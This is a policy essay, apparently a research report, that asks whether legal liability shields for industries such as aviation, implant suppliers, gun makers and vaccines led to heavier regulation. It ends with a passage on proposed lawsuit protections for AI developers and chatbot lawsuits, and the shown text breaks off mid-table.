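In May 2020, when Congress was debating whether to protect businesses from Covid-19 lawsuits, the Congressional Research Service published one such list of 13 federal shield statutes. Grey repeats it in a footnote.

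| Statute | Whom it protects | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu programme, 1976 | Vaccine makers and health workers | The government paid claims and the programme ended |
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Vaccine makers and health workers | Campaigns for repeal, strongest since the pandemic |
| Westfall Act, 1988 | Federal employees | The government pays instead |
| Food donation, 1996 | Donors of food to charity | Congress widened it in 2023 |
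| Volunteer Protection Act, 1997 | Volunteers | No notable reaction |
| Biomaterials, 1998 | Suppliers of materials for implants | No notable reaction |
| Y2K Act, 1999 | Companies facing claims over a computer fault | The risk passed |
| Air transportation, 2001 | Airlines and others sued over September 11 | A public fund paid most victims |
| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Sellers of anti-terrorism technology | Brief outcry in 2018, when MGM Resorts used it against survivors of a mass shooting |
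| Project BioShield, 2004 | Government research contractors | The government pays instead |
| Firearms, 2005 | Gun makers and sellers | State laws that work around it |
| PREP Act, 2005 | Makers and providers of emergency medical products | Campaigns for repeal since the pandemic |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Volunteer health workers | Ended with the Covid-19 emergency |

Only three of the 13 shields, those for childhood vaccines, emergency medical products and guns, have faced long campaigns to repeal or get around them. Vaccines are the only case where heavy new federal rules might be a reaction to the shield, and even there the link is weak.

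Heavy federal regulation also followed the airline shield, but the September 11 attacks led to both. Congress limited the airlines' liability eleven days after the attacks, and two months later it gave the job of screening passengers to a new federal agency.

The list is still an imperfect sample. The Congressional Research Service warned that it was incomplete, and it leaves out the shields for small aircraft, nuclear power and online platforms. About half of its statutes protect volunteers, donors, public employees or contractors whose liability the government covers, and groups such as food donors were unlikely to face heavy regulation anyway. Few of the other statutes protected a new industry.

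*Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) has a longer list, which includes two shields that did provoke a reaction. In November 2002, while parents were suing over a mercury-based preservative, Congress protected the makers of vaccine ingredients, and it repealed the protection within three months. In 1997 it capped the total that passengers could collect after a rail accident at $200 million, and it raised the cap to about $295 million after a derailment in Philadelphia killed eight people in 2015. The repeal and the higher cap each moved the industry concerned back towards ordinary liability.

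### Aircraft older than 18 years

By the early 1990s American companies had almost stopped making small private planes. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that sales of general aviation aircraft, meaning civil aircraft other than airliners, fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. A plane can fly for half a century, and people could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 but still spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Beech, a rival, studied 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture. Many still led to lawsuits, and each claim cost Beech an average of $530,000 to defend.

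The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars lawsuits against the manufacturer of a plane more than 18 years old if the plane has fewer than 20 seats and does not fly scheduled services. Each replacement part has its own 18-year period. The act does not protect a company that hid a danger from the Federal Aviation Administration, and people hurt on the ground can still sue. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 8. Pilots were the most likely victims, but their association supported the act because its members wanted affordable planes. A machinists' union also supported it, though the union opposed wider limits on lawsuits.

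Cessna opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *General Aviation* (2001) that most measures of the industry had been falling before the act and rose afterwards. According to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*, the GAO called the act the "most significant contributor" to the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the popularity of shared ownership. Sales reached 2,816 aircraft in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Critics of the act had blamed the earlier collapse on recessions, a luxury tax, a shortage of pilots and overproduction in the 1970s, and the modest recovery suggests that they were partly right.

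The effect on accidents is harder to measure, because better designs and more careful pilots both make flying safer. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) separated the two by looking at planes that turned 18 after the act had passed. The owners had just lost the right to sue, but the manufacturers could do little about designs that were already decades old. Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and found that accidents fell by about 11 per cent once owners could no longer sue, after allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. They found almost the same drop when they looked only at models that reached 18 after 1994, and no drop when they tested 1987 as a false date for the law. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a similar figure, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Tabarrok's Marginal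 Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) puts the published estimate at 13.6 per cent.

Owners seem to have become more careful. They flew the older planes much less at night and retired more of them. Among planes that crashed only because of bad weather, which should be a fairly random sample, pilots who could not sue were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

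This result complicates the first step of the backlash claim, because a shield can make victims take more care. Helland and Tabarrok chose to study planes whose design was already fixed, so the result doesn't show whether manufacturers take less care over new ones. A company designing a plane now can still be sued over it for 18 years, which is probably enough to keep it careful. Some defects last longer than that. Beech spent more than 25 years denying a weakness in the tail of one of its best-known models, although the exception for hiding dangers might have let victims sue anyway.

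No heavy regulation followed. In 2004 the FAA approved a class of light aircraft with easier requirements for pilots, and in 2013 Congress told it to simplify the design rules for small planes. As lawyers looked for other people to sue, some of the liability moved to repair shops and flight schools, whose insurance premiums tripled in some cases. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, describes the frustration of crash victims and their lawyers and proposes amendments, but Congress has not adopted any.

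### Suppliers of implant materials

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. About 1,600 patients and spouses then sued DuPont, which had supplied roughly five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market.

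Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the damage by counting patents. They used a text search to sort American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into implants and other devices, then compared them before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the products that had failed could not drive the result. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily find other suppliers. The suppliers' research on plastics did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

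The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that only supply material for implants from liability, as long as the material meets the agreed specification. Within four or five years, American companies' patenting of implants returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence of the act's effect, since manufacturers had also found new suppliers and offered them better guarantees. By 2016 courts had tested the act five times, and the supplier had won every time.

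Patients had little reason to campaign against the act because they could still sue the company that designed the implant. The act also preserved that company's incentive to make its implants safe. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, find that lawsuits over medical devices appear to lead companies to develop safer ones. The act's weakness is that patients whose manufacturer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, may now have nobody to sue.

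Jaw and breast implants were heavily regulated without a shield. The FDA moved breast implants into its strictest class in 1988 and jaw implants in 1993, and then required their makers to apply for approval. Patients could sue throughout, and thousands did.

### A computer fault that did little harm

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and companies feared that they would treat 2000 as 1900. In July 1999 Congress passed the Y2K Act to limit the lawsuits that might follow. It made most defendants responsible only for their own share of a loss, capped punitive damages against small companies at $250,000 or less, and restricted claims for lost profits. It did not cover claims for personal injury or death. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

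The US software industry avoided heavy regulation after the Y2K Act, but that is not evidence against the backlash claim, because the Y2K bug had hardly any victims. The act mainly shows the risk of counting shields without checking whether anybody needed to sue.

### Guns

Between 1998 and 2004, at least 33 American cities and other local governments sued gun manufacturers, arguing for example that the companies marketed guns carelessly. The National Rifle Association lobbied for protection, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns. Opponents of the act said the suits were failing anyway. Grey notes that the shield has no end date, and that people did not consider gun making a critical industry, as they did health care in an emergency or the airlines after September 11.

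Congress justified the act partly by saying that federal, state and local law already regulated guns heavily. That is true of who may buy and sell them, but the federal consumer product safety agency has no power over guns. In Shavell's theory, removing lawsuits gives a legislature a reason to add safety rules. Congress added one small rule in the same statute, requiring sellers to supply a storage or safety device with most handguns.

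The most important of the act's six exceptions allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used it to sue Remington under a Connecticut law against unfair advertising, and the case settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2021 New York declared the improper sale or marketing of guns a public nuisance, so that breaking its law would fall within the exception. New Jersey, Delaware, California and several other states passed similar laws, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's in 2025. But the shield is still strong, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously used it to throw out a suit in which the Mexican government accused American manufacturers of helping gun traffickers.

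These state laws are a clear backlash against the shield, though it took 16 years to begin. They don't show that the shield led to heavier regulation of guns. The main federal gun law since 2005, passed in 2022 after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, mostly tightened background checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes. Several states have banned the sale of certain rifles, but California did so in 1989, long before the shield. Many other states have made it easier to carry a gun. The simplest explanation for this mixed record is that the parties disagree about guns, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Second Amendment limits what any legislature can do.

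Gun deaths have exceeded 40,000 a year since 2020, and hardly any of the victims' families have collected anything from a manufacturer, yet the gun industry is not among the most strictly regulated in the country. This case is a better fit for Carson's warning that protected industries become hard to regulate than for the idea that uncompensated harm usually leads to heavy regulation.

### Flight, cars and modified crops

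*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) draws lessons from commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Of the three, only the internet began with a broad statutory shield in the United States. The other two, like cars, ended up with strict rules in at least one major market.

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, a dozen years after the first scheduled passenger flight. People hurt in crashes could already sue for negligence, and some states had made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. Lawsuits may still have been rare. *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham 2012) argues that uncertainty about whether a claim can succeed may keep people from suing over an innovation for a long time. Aviation companies, rather than uncompensated victims, pushed for the law, because crashes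 by untrained pilots in war-surplus planes were frightening away customers and investors.

In 1934 the United States joined the Warsaw Convention, a treaty that capped what an airline owed each passenger on an international flight at about $8,300. In 1938 Congress put fares and routes under federal control, but it was responding to ruinous competition for airmail contracts and to safety worries after a 1935 crash that killed a senator, rather than to the cap. The new controls also covered domestic flights, which had no such cap. Congress created a stronger aviation agency in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

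Car makers had faced negligence suits from injured owners since Cardozo's Buick ruling of 1916. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set binding design standards for every new car. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had appeared in November 1965, and in March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. The book's first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, over which General Motors already faced about a hundred lawsuits. Those suits helped to reveal the danger, as Wagner's argument about lawsuits and information would predict.

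The law on cars had one gap, because courts disagreed about whether a manufacturer had to design a car to protect people in a crash that something else had caused. A federal appeals court said no in April 1966, and another said yes in 1968. The new standards required seat belts and collapsible steering columns, which addressed this kind of injury. The 1966 ruling came only five months before the act and had little to do with the Senate's anger at General Motors, so it gives the backlash claim weak support even if the gap is counted as a judge-made shield. Congress also wanted lawsuits to continue alongside federal standards, and wrote into the act that meeting a standard does not free a company from ordinary lawsuits.

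Genetically modified crops are the best comparison of the three, because the same companies sold the same technology on two continents. The European Community began requiring official consent for releasing modified organisms in 1990, before any such crop was on sale. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, and it later added strict rules on approval, tracing and labelling. The companies had no special liability shield. Europe's 1985 law on defective products imposed strict liability but exempted unprocessed farm produce, and most countries kept that exemption until the EU removed it around 2000.

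Europe regulated genetically modified crops much more strictly than the United States did, but liability shields can't explain the difference, since neither gave the companies one. Nobody had shown that the crops had injured anyone. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in late 1996, months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and many Europeans no longer believed official assurances about food. In the United States, farmers sued Bayer after its unapproved rice contaminated their harvests, and in 2011 the company agreed to pay up to $750 million.

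### What keeps a shield quiet

Whether a shield provokes backlash seems to depend a great deal on its scope. The aviation and biomaterials acts each barred one kind of claim and left victims either someone else to sue or a long period in which to sue the manufacturer. The gun act barred most claims against a whole industry, and the shooter can rarely pay damages.

Compensation from another source can replace lawsuits. Congress capped American and United Airlines' liability for September 11 at their insurance coverage, about $1.5 billion each, and set up a public fund. About 97 per cent of eligible people claimed from it, families of the dead received almost $6 billion, and fewer than 90 people sued. With so few lawsuits, less evidence about the airlines came out, and the official commission on the attacks did not specifically address the airlines' failures. But the 1986 vaccine act also had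 a fairly generous fund and became contested anyway.

Some shields have drawn no backlash only because nobody has been hurt yet. Most American states protect blood banks from strict liability by treating a transfusion as a service, not the sale of a product. These laws attracted little attention until the 1980s, when thousands of people with haemophilia caught HIV from treatments made from donated blood. Many lost their lawsuits. The FDA tightened its supervision of the blood supply, and in 1998 Congress authorised payments of $100,000 to each infected patient. This case fits the backlash claim better than anything on the 2020 list. But France and Canada also overhauled their blood services after the same disaster, so strict rules did not depend on American liability law.

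An expiry date gives critics a chance to object without having to win a repeal. Thirty states protected businesses from Covid-19 lawsuits in 2020 and 2021. When some of these laws began to lapse, the pressure was to revive them, although Grey thinks they were probably unnecessary because few people could have proved where they caught the virus. But renewal can become routine. Congress set a $100 million limit on claims against airlines by people on the ground after a terrorist attack. The limit was initially for six months, and Congress then extended it for years.

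Finally, people resent a shield less if they like whoever it protects. Congress has protected teachers who keep order in a classroom, passengers who help in a medical emergency on a plane, and bystanders who use a defibrillator on a stranger. These people rarely harm anyone or profit from the protection, so it is hard to tell whether sympathy or the small number of injuries explains the lack of backlash. The effects of the other features are also hard to separate, because the gun act combines a broad scope, no fund, no end date, many victims and an unpopular beneficiary. With only three contested shields on the list, nobody can say which feature matters most. The biomaterials act is the best evidence that a shield can avoid backlash without a popular beneficiary, since it protected some of the largest chemical companies in the world and hardly anybody minded.

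## Taken together, do the cases show a regular pendulum?

None of the shielded industries went through all five steps of the backlash claim. The table lists the main cases, starting with the shielded industries. The number in brackets is how many years passed between the liability shield and the next heavy regulation of the activity.

| Case | Shield | Early? | Next heavy regulation | Trigger | Backlash against | Swing back |
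|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway workers | Court doctrines, 1842 | Yes | 1893 (51) | Coupling accidents | Activity and shield | No |
| Nuclear power | Liability cap, 1957 | Yes | 1971 (14) | Court ruling, then Three Mile Island | Activity and shield | Partial, since 2024 |
| Childhood vaccines | Immunity with a fund, 1986 | No | 2025 (39) | New health secretary | Activity | No |
| Small aircraft | No suits after 18 years, 1994 | No | None | None | Neither | n/a |
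| Michigan medicines | Immunity, 1995 | No | None | Dismissed claims | Shield | No |
| US online platforms | Immunity, 1996 | Yes | 2025 (29) | Intimate images posted without consent | Activity and shield | No |
| Implant materials | Immunity for suppliers, 1998 | No | None | None | Neither | n/a |
| EU online platforms | Conditional protection, 2000 | Yes | 2022 (22) | No single event | Activity | No |
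| Airlines, September 11 claims | Liability cap, 2001 | No | 2001 (under 1) | The attacks | Activity | No |
| Guns | Immunity, 2005 | No | Some state bans | Gun violence | Mainly the shield | Mixed |
| Blood products | State laws, various dates | Unclear | From the 1980s | HIV infections | Activity | No |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Near-total immunity, 2020 | Yes | 2025 (5) | New health secretary | Activity | Too soon |
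| Railway freight rates | None | n/a | 1906 | Unequal charges | n/a | Yes, 1980 |
| Commercial flight safety | None | n/a | 1926 | Crashes | n/a | No |
| Medicines | None | n/a | 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | n/a | No |
| Cars | None | n/a | 1966 | Nader's book and the General Motors scandal | n/a | No |
| Modified crops, EU | None | n/a | 1990 | Worries about safety | n/a | Little |

The table leaves out shields that few people had reason to test, such as those for volunteers and for the Y2K bug. It also leaves out medical devices, whose shield became strong only in 2008, long after strict rules began. Including these would mostly add cases in which no heavy new regulation followed.

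Several entries are judgement calls. The first row belongs only if the courts once favoured the railways. Reactors already needed federal licences before the cap, so the next tightening could be the public hearings of 1957, the environmental ruling of 1971 or the response to Three Mile Island in 1979. The 2025 entry for American platforms is a narrow federal law, and counting to the first state laws instead would shorten the delay to 25 years. The vaccine rules of 2025 appear twice because they affected products under two shields.

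### How many cases pass each step

| Step | Clearly | Arguably | Little or no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies take less care, or victims go unpaid | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Harm or anger grows | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Heavy regulation of the activity follows | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. The rules are heavier than they would have been | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 5. The law swings back | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The counts cover 12 shields. Four cases are clear in the first step because railway workers, Michigan patients, users of American platforms and people infected by blood products all lost claims because of a shield. Guns and Covid-19 vaccines are arguable because many of the blocked claims might have failed anyway. Nuclear power is arguable because the cap probably weakens care a little, but no American accident has come close to reaching the cap.

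Michigan fails the third step because its legislature only restored lawsuits. The airlines pass it, but the attacks explain the new airport screening, so passing the third step is weak evidence that the shield mattered.

Nobody can show that any of the 12 shields made later rules heavier. The three arguable cases are railway workers, American platforms and Covid-19 vaccines. In each, the shield left a gap and later rules addressed something close to it. The only arguable swing back is the recent loosening of nuclear rules.

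Few of the shields fit the claim's description of broad protection for a young industry. Five came early, but two of those are not broad. Europe's platforms lose their protection once they know about illegal material, and the nuclear cap now lets victims collect billions of dollars. The other three cover American platforms, Covid-19 vaccines and injuries to railway workers. Judges made the railway shield, and the Covid-19 shield covered a new product from an old industry. Only Section 230, the American platform shield, fits without qualification, and the United States regulates platforms less than Europe does.

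Heavy regulation took 51, 29 and 5 years to arrive in those three cases. Even allowing for some irregularity, these delays vary too much for anyone to predict the next swing.

### Pendulum or ratchet in financial regulation

Most of the research on whether strict regulation comes and goes concerns banks and stock markets. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, believes that financial rules follow a "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he explains that a crash makes the public angry enough for legislators to pass strict laws over the industry's objections. When attention moves on, banks out-lobby investors and depositors, who are more numerous but poorly organised. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he describes the retreat as half-hearted implementation, then weak enforcement, then changes to the law itself.

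The curve is irregular even in Coffee's own examples. After the South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, Parliament banned companies from selling shares without a royal charter, and the ban lasted until the railways needed to raise large amounts of capital. The American laws that followed the 1929 crash lasted about half a century. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis, and began loosening financial rules in 2012. Coffee found no similar retreat in the European Union, where no single party can take control and reverse the previous majority's laws. He attributes the curve to lobbying, and liability shields play no part in his account.

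Yale law professor Roberta Romano sees a ratchet in much the same history. She argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014) that Congress legislates during a crisis, when it knows little about the causes, and adopts ready-made proposals. The resulting mistakes are hard to undo because the American political system makes any law hard to repeal.

Romano tested this in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), using 25 important banking laws. Ten were passed during one of three financial crises or in the two years after it. To measure regulation, Romano counted restrictive words, which impose duties on companies, in federal banking rules. The count grew by 17 per cent in the year after a crisis law and by 3 per cent in the year after any other law. This comparison uses six crisis laws and eleven others, because the rest were passed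 too close together to separate. Deregulation sometimes reduced the count, most of all in the late 1990s, but by the early 2000s the count had passed its old peak.

But rules also grow without crises. Restrictive words increased by about 10 per cent a year between 1961 and 1976, when there was no banking crisis on Romano's list, almost as fast as after the crashes of 1929 (12 per cent) and 2008 (11 per cent). After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, they increased by only 2 per cent a year.

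Coffee and Romano may both be right, because the text of the rules can keep growing while their effect rises and falls. Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under close supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. That freed many banks from strict rules without removing many restrictive words. Romano acknowledges that word counts can also miss lax enforcement, which is where Coffee says the retreat begins.

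The strongest statistical evidence for a pendulum comes from outside the United States. In *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019) scored the financial rules of 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 on matters such as interest rates, state ownership of banks and movements of money across borders. Governments tightened control in the first two years after a banking crisis, then loosened it, and within a decade their markets were as free as before, sometimes freer. The average effects were small, and the pattern was not clear within the European Union.

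Saka and colleagues' pendulum may have little to do with public opinion. Governments take over failing banks and restrict withdrawals of capital to survive an emergency, so it isn't surprising that they stop when it ends. A requirement to test medicines has no such natural end. The study also didn't measure liability.

### Bursts of change without a rhythm

Some researchers doubt that crises explain financial laws. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge 2022) ranked American laws by importance with a method borrowed from search engines, which treat a page as important if others cite it. The idea that major laws come from crises fitted securities laws well but banking laws much less well. Even on Romano's list, 15 of the 25 banking laws were not responses to a crisis.

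*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) attributes seven major American laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, to events as different as close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic. In each case, someone with a proposal built a temporary coalition, which often changed the proposal. On this view, it is almost impossible to predict which event will lead to a law.

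The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have a more general theory of why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* summarises their argument that policymakers can't follow every problem, so they watch a few signs and ignore the rest. Errors build up until nobody can overlook them. Policymakers then make sweeping changes, perhaps too sweeping, and the new policy stays in place. Baumgartner and Jones based the theory partly on news coverage and congressional hearings, including those on nuclear power.

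The theory doesn't require a liability shield, but if a shield keeps dangers hidden, as Wagner's argument suggests, errors could build up for longer and make the later change bigger. The theory predicts that another long period of stability would follow that change, rather than a swing back.

A crisis doesn't always lead to stricter rules either. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book, describes how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises with measures ranging from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. *Recalibrating risk*, a chapter of the book (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), notes the extensive literature on disasters that do spur regulation. That literature usually starts from a disaster rather than a change in liability law, so it reveals little about what a shield adds.

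### Do limits on lawsuits lead to more regulation?

The backlash claim would be much stronger with evidence that legislators add rules when lawsuits become harder to bring. The most closely related studies reach different conclusions, and none tests that exact question.

Eric Helland, who also studied the aircraft shield, and the law professor Jonathan Klick examined class actions against 130 insurance companies between 1992 and 2002 in *The Tradeoff Between Regulation and Litigation* (2007). Lawyers filed no fewer cases where regulation was stricter, although they should have if lawsuits and regulation replaced each other. There was some sign that the two rose together. Lawyers were influenced more by whether similar cases had already succeeded. *Regulation and Litigation* (2013) likewise finds that states with more regulation tend to have more litigation.

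Helland and Klick then asked whether people sue more where regulators are too close to the industry. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is Class Action Litigation a Response to Regulatory Capture?* (2013), they found more lawsuits in states with elected insurance commissioners, who should be harder to capture than appointed ones. The difference disappeared once they controlled for other factors. They suggested that lawsuits and regulation may operate independently.

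This fits poorly with Shavell's prediction that regulation should increase when lawsuits decrease, but it doesn't refute it. Voters who distrust insurers may well want both regulation and lawsuits. To separate the effect of lawsuits on regulation from the effect of voters' attitudes, a researcher needs something that restricts lawsuits without changing what voters want from regulators.

Swanson's *The Impact of Private Litigation on the Strategy of SEC Public Enforcement* comes closest to testing for a pendulum. It studies two Supreme Court rulings that made it harder for private parties to sue. After the rulings, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pursued more of the affected companies. But the agency had no extra money, so it neglected other companies and its backlog grew. It also became more vulnerable to industry influence, and the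 overall threat of punishment did not return to its earlier level.

Swanson's result supports one part of the backlash theory, because the SEC responded to the gap the rulings left. It also supports Carson's worry that protected industries become harder to control. But the SEC was enforcing existing rules, and the study does not show that anyone wrote stricter ones.

Regulators and courts can also pull back at the same time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 12* (2026) complains that the SEC is cutting back enforcement while tolerating clauses that send shareholders' claims to private arbitration. It adds that, according to empirical studies, neither public nor private enforcement is a good substitute for the other. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (2025) reports that some scholars find stronger SEC oversight leads to more investor lawsuits.

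American states would allow a better test because they have limited lawsuits at different times. Economists have used those differences to study other outcomes. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied fatal accidents other than car crashes. Campbell, Kessler and Shepherd (1995), in *The Causes and Effects of Liability Reform*, used industry data from 1969 to 1990, and a study published by the Cato Institute compared limits on damages with patents. *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* instead uses insurance regulation, among other factors, to explain when states limited lawsuits. No published study seems to have tested whether a state that protects an industry from lawsuits later regulates it more heavily.

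In 1869, states began adding safety rules for mines and factories to the ordinary law of negligence. Nearly all of them gave employers the same three defences against injured workers, so the defences can't explain why some states regulated decades before others. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, reports that coal states with more unions, bigger industries or larger mines tended to act earlier. Large coal companies managed to narrow the rules and to have them enforced more against workers than against managers. In manufacturing, states with larger factories adopted rules sooner, but Fishback could not tell whether reformers had imposed the rules on large companies or the companies had wanted to burden smaller rivals.

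### Which shape each case resembles

Only price rules come close to a pendulum. Railway freight rates and airline fares each went through a single swing, and neither swing had anything to do with protection from injury lawsuits. Nuclear power may be halfway through a swing of its own, if the new licensing rules last.

Safety rules seem to tighten over time without loosening again, whether or not the industry had a shield. This happened with railways, medicines, cars and airliners, and with vaccines until 1986. European platform law has also only become stricter so far. Steamboats followed this pattern even earlier, as *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and by July Congress had required steamboat inspections. The law left each inspector to decide what was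 safe. In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed detailed rules on boilers and lifeboats 33 days later, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. In 1865 more than 1,700 people died on the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat with a badly repaired boiler. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, and the Coast Guard still does its work.

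Coffee offers a possible explanation for the difference between safety and finance. Strict laws last longer when the public remembers a villain and can see what the law is for. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, nobody could seriously propose repealing the rules on mutual funds, but banks could quietly lobby over the definition of a risky institution. The public understands the danger of poisoned medicine and exploding boilers, which makes the rules against them hard to attack.

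The remaining cases involve one shock or none. Airport screening and the new rules on blood products each followed a single catastrophe. The vaccine rules of 2025 followed a change of government. For small aircraft and implant materials, little changed after the shield took effect. Europe's rules on genetically modified crops tightened once and have stayed strict for most of them.

Liability law has swung more visibly than regulation. People could once sue gun makers, online platforms and, in Michigan, drug sellers, then mostly lost that right, and have since regained some of it. The backlash was against the shields rather than the activities they protected.

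### Limits of the evidence

Twelve shields are too few for much statistical reasoning, and 11 of them are American, so the same legislators and judges appear repeatedly. If seven in ten important new technologies end up heavily regulated with or without a shield, there is about a one in three chance that heavy regulation would follow all three of the early and broad shields.

Nobody knows whether seven in ten is the right figure. All five unshielded cases in the table ended in heavy regulation because they were chosen for that outcome. A fair estimate would need technologies chosen without regard to what happened later, including those that had neither a shield nor strict rules.

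Industries also don't receive shields at random. Dangerous industries such as nuclear power tend to get both shields and strict rules, which makes shields look more harmful than they are. Other shields came after a wave of lawsuits. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the 1980s makers of vaccines and aircraft were among many who struggled to buy insurance because liability had become unpredictable. A later backlash in such an industry may continue the old dispute.

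But popular industries may find it easier both to obtain a shield and to escape regulation, which would hide a real backlash effect. It is impossible to say which bias is larger.

Early shields are especially hard to study. Graham observes that the first users of an innovation have more trouble recovering damages than later users, once it has a mass audience. A shield granted in the first few years may therefore block almost nothing for a decade or more, and any effects will appear alongside those of the industry's growth.

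Finally, some of the cases are unfinished. Congress protected implant suppliers in 1998 and gun makers in 2005. Railway workers waited 51 years for a federal safety law, so a supporter of the backlash claim could reasonably say it is too early to count either shield as evidence against the claim. Critics could reply that, by that standard, no one could judge the gun shield until 2056.

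## What protection from lawsuits have AI developers sought, and how have governments responded?

No American statute gives AI developers a general shield from lawsuits. Dean Ball, who favors a partial one, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that tort liability almost certainly covers at least some of the harm AI developers cause. He calls tort liability the country's default way of governing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

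A senator, an Illinois legislator and Ball have each proposed a shield from lawsuits for AI developers since 2025. None of the three proposals had become law by December 2026. Meanwhile, governments put much tighter controls on the industry.

### Suing over what a chatbot writes

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and it treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the company behind it is probably at least partly responsible for them. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

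Some lawyers disagree. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that a chatbot depends on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does. The argument is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it gives a user personal advice.

Companies have mostly tried other defences. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the company relied on the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. At that point no jury had decided whether a chatbot maker is liable for a user's death.

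The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI blamed misuse of the product and listed Section 230 among its defences. Developers can win without immunity. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the person who read the accusation had not believed it.

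States have mostly responded by adding duties. California's "Adam's Law", named after a teenager who died after consulting ChatGPT, sets rules for chatbots. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI negotiated over the law. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write such laws so that they exempt some of their key products. Exemptions from safety rules do not affect the right to sue. In Illinois, the privacy group EPIC backed a bill, HB 5044, that would classify chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm, according to EPIC (2026).

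### Three proposed shields

The proposals differ a good deal in which victims would lose the right to sue.

| Proposal | Lawsuits it would block | What the developer must do | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's safe harbour, 2025 | Tort claims over customers' misuse of a model | Pass yearly audits by a licensed private body | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of certification |
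| RISE Act, 2025 | Claims over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI for their clients | Publish the model's specifications and known limits, and keep them up to date | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud |
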